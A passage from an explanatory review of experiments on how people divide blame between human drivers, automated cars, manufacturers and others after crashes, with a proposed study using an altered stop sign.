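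They tested this on another 200 people by changing the clues before the accident. A pedestrian about to step out faced either towards the road or away from it. Two people at the kerb were either quarrelling or chatting pleasantly, and a lorry replaced the bus in half the cases. With strong clues, participants blamed the human driver more, and with weak clues they blamed the computer more. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.032), so the study needs repeating.

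These beliefs roughly match the evidence, since driverless cars can react faster than people but have crashed after wrongly predicting how others would move. People seem to judge the car's abilities more accurately here than they do with altered signs, perhaps because most people know that computers are fast, but few have heard that a sticker can change how a computer reads a sign.

### Why the results differ

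Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who else was in the car. In the cases where Awad and Levine found that people put little blame on the machine, it always had a human partner. Franklin and Zhang compared a machine driving alone with a person driving alone. A passenger in a driverless car isn't an obvious person to blame in place of a driver, so people blame others. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided the blame among five parties. When the car was fully automated, they put little on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

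The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver When Accidents Happen*, however, describes a study of partly automated cars in which people blamed the automation and its maker more than the driver. Wording may explain some such results. Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du, who also found more blame for the machine, called its error a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness".

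Averaging over different scenarios can also hide a reversal. If Franklin and colleagues had used Zhang's six scenarios and reported only the average, the car would have come out worse, and readers would not have seen that the bus scenario reversed the result. "Complex" situations can require either a fast reaction or a good guess about what someone will do, and people expect different things of a machine in each case.

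The outcome also affects blame, but not consistently. In Zhang's first experiment, people blamed the computer more than the human driver after an accident but not after a near miss. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 people judged a person, a group or a robot that knowingly took a serious risk, and they blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people are wary of excusing the humans behind a robot once somebody has been hurt. Participants also rejected the option of saying that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a figurative sense, so at least some blame for machines may rest on a literal belief that they know things.

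In all these experiments, people judged written descriptions of crashes, most of which left little doubt about what happened. A newer question is how people judge a car that breaks a traffic rule on purpose, as a person might to get round an obstacle. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues examined how far the public will tolerate this in situations of varying urgency.

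An altered stop sign would be useful in an experiment on blame, because existing results suggest different outcomes. Suppose a car with driver assistance misses the sign and hits someone. Awad and Levine's results suggest that people would mainly blame the driver, who could read the sign and didn't brake. But if people think the car could read the sign just as well, as Garcia's participants did, they may blame the car for missing something so obvious. Telling half the participants beforehand that stickers can fool a camera would show whether knowing what the car can see changes whom they blame.
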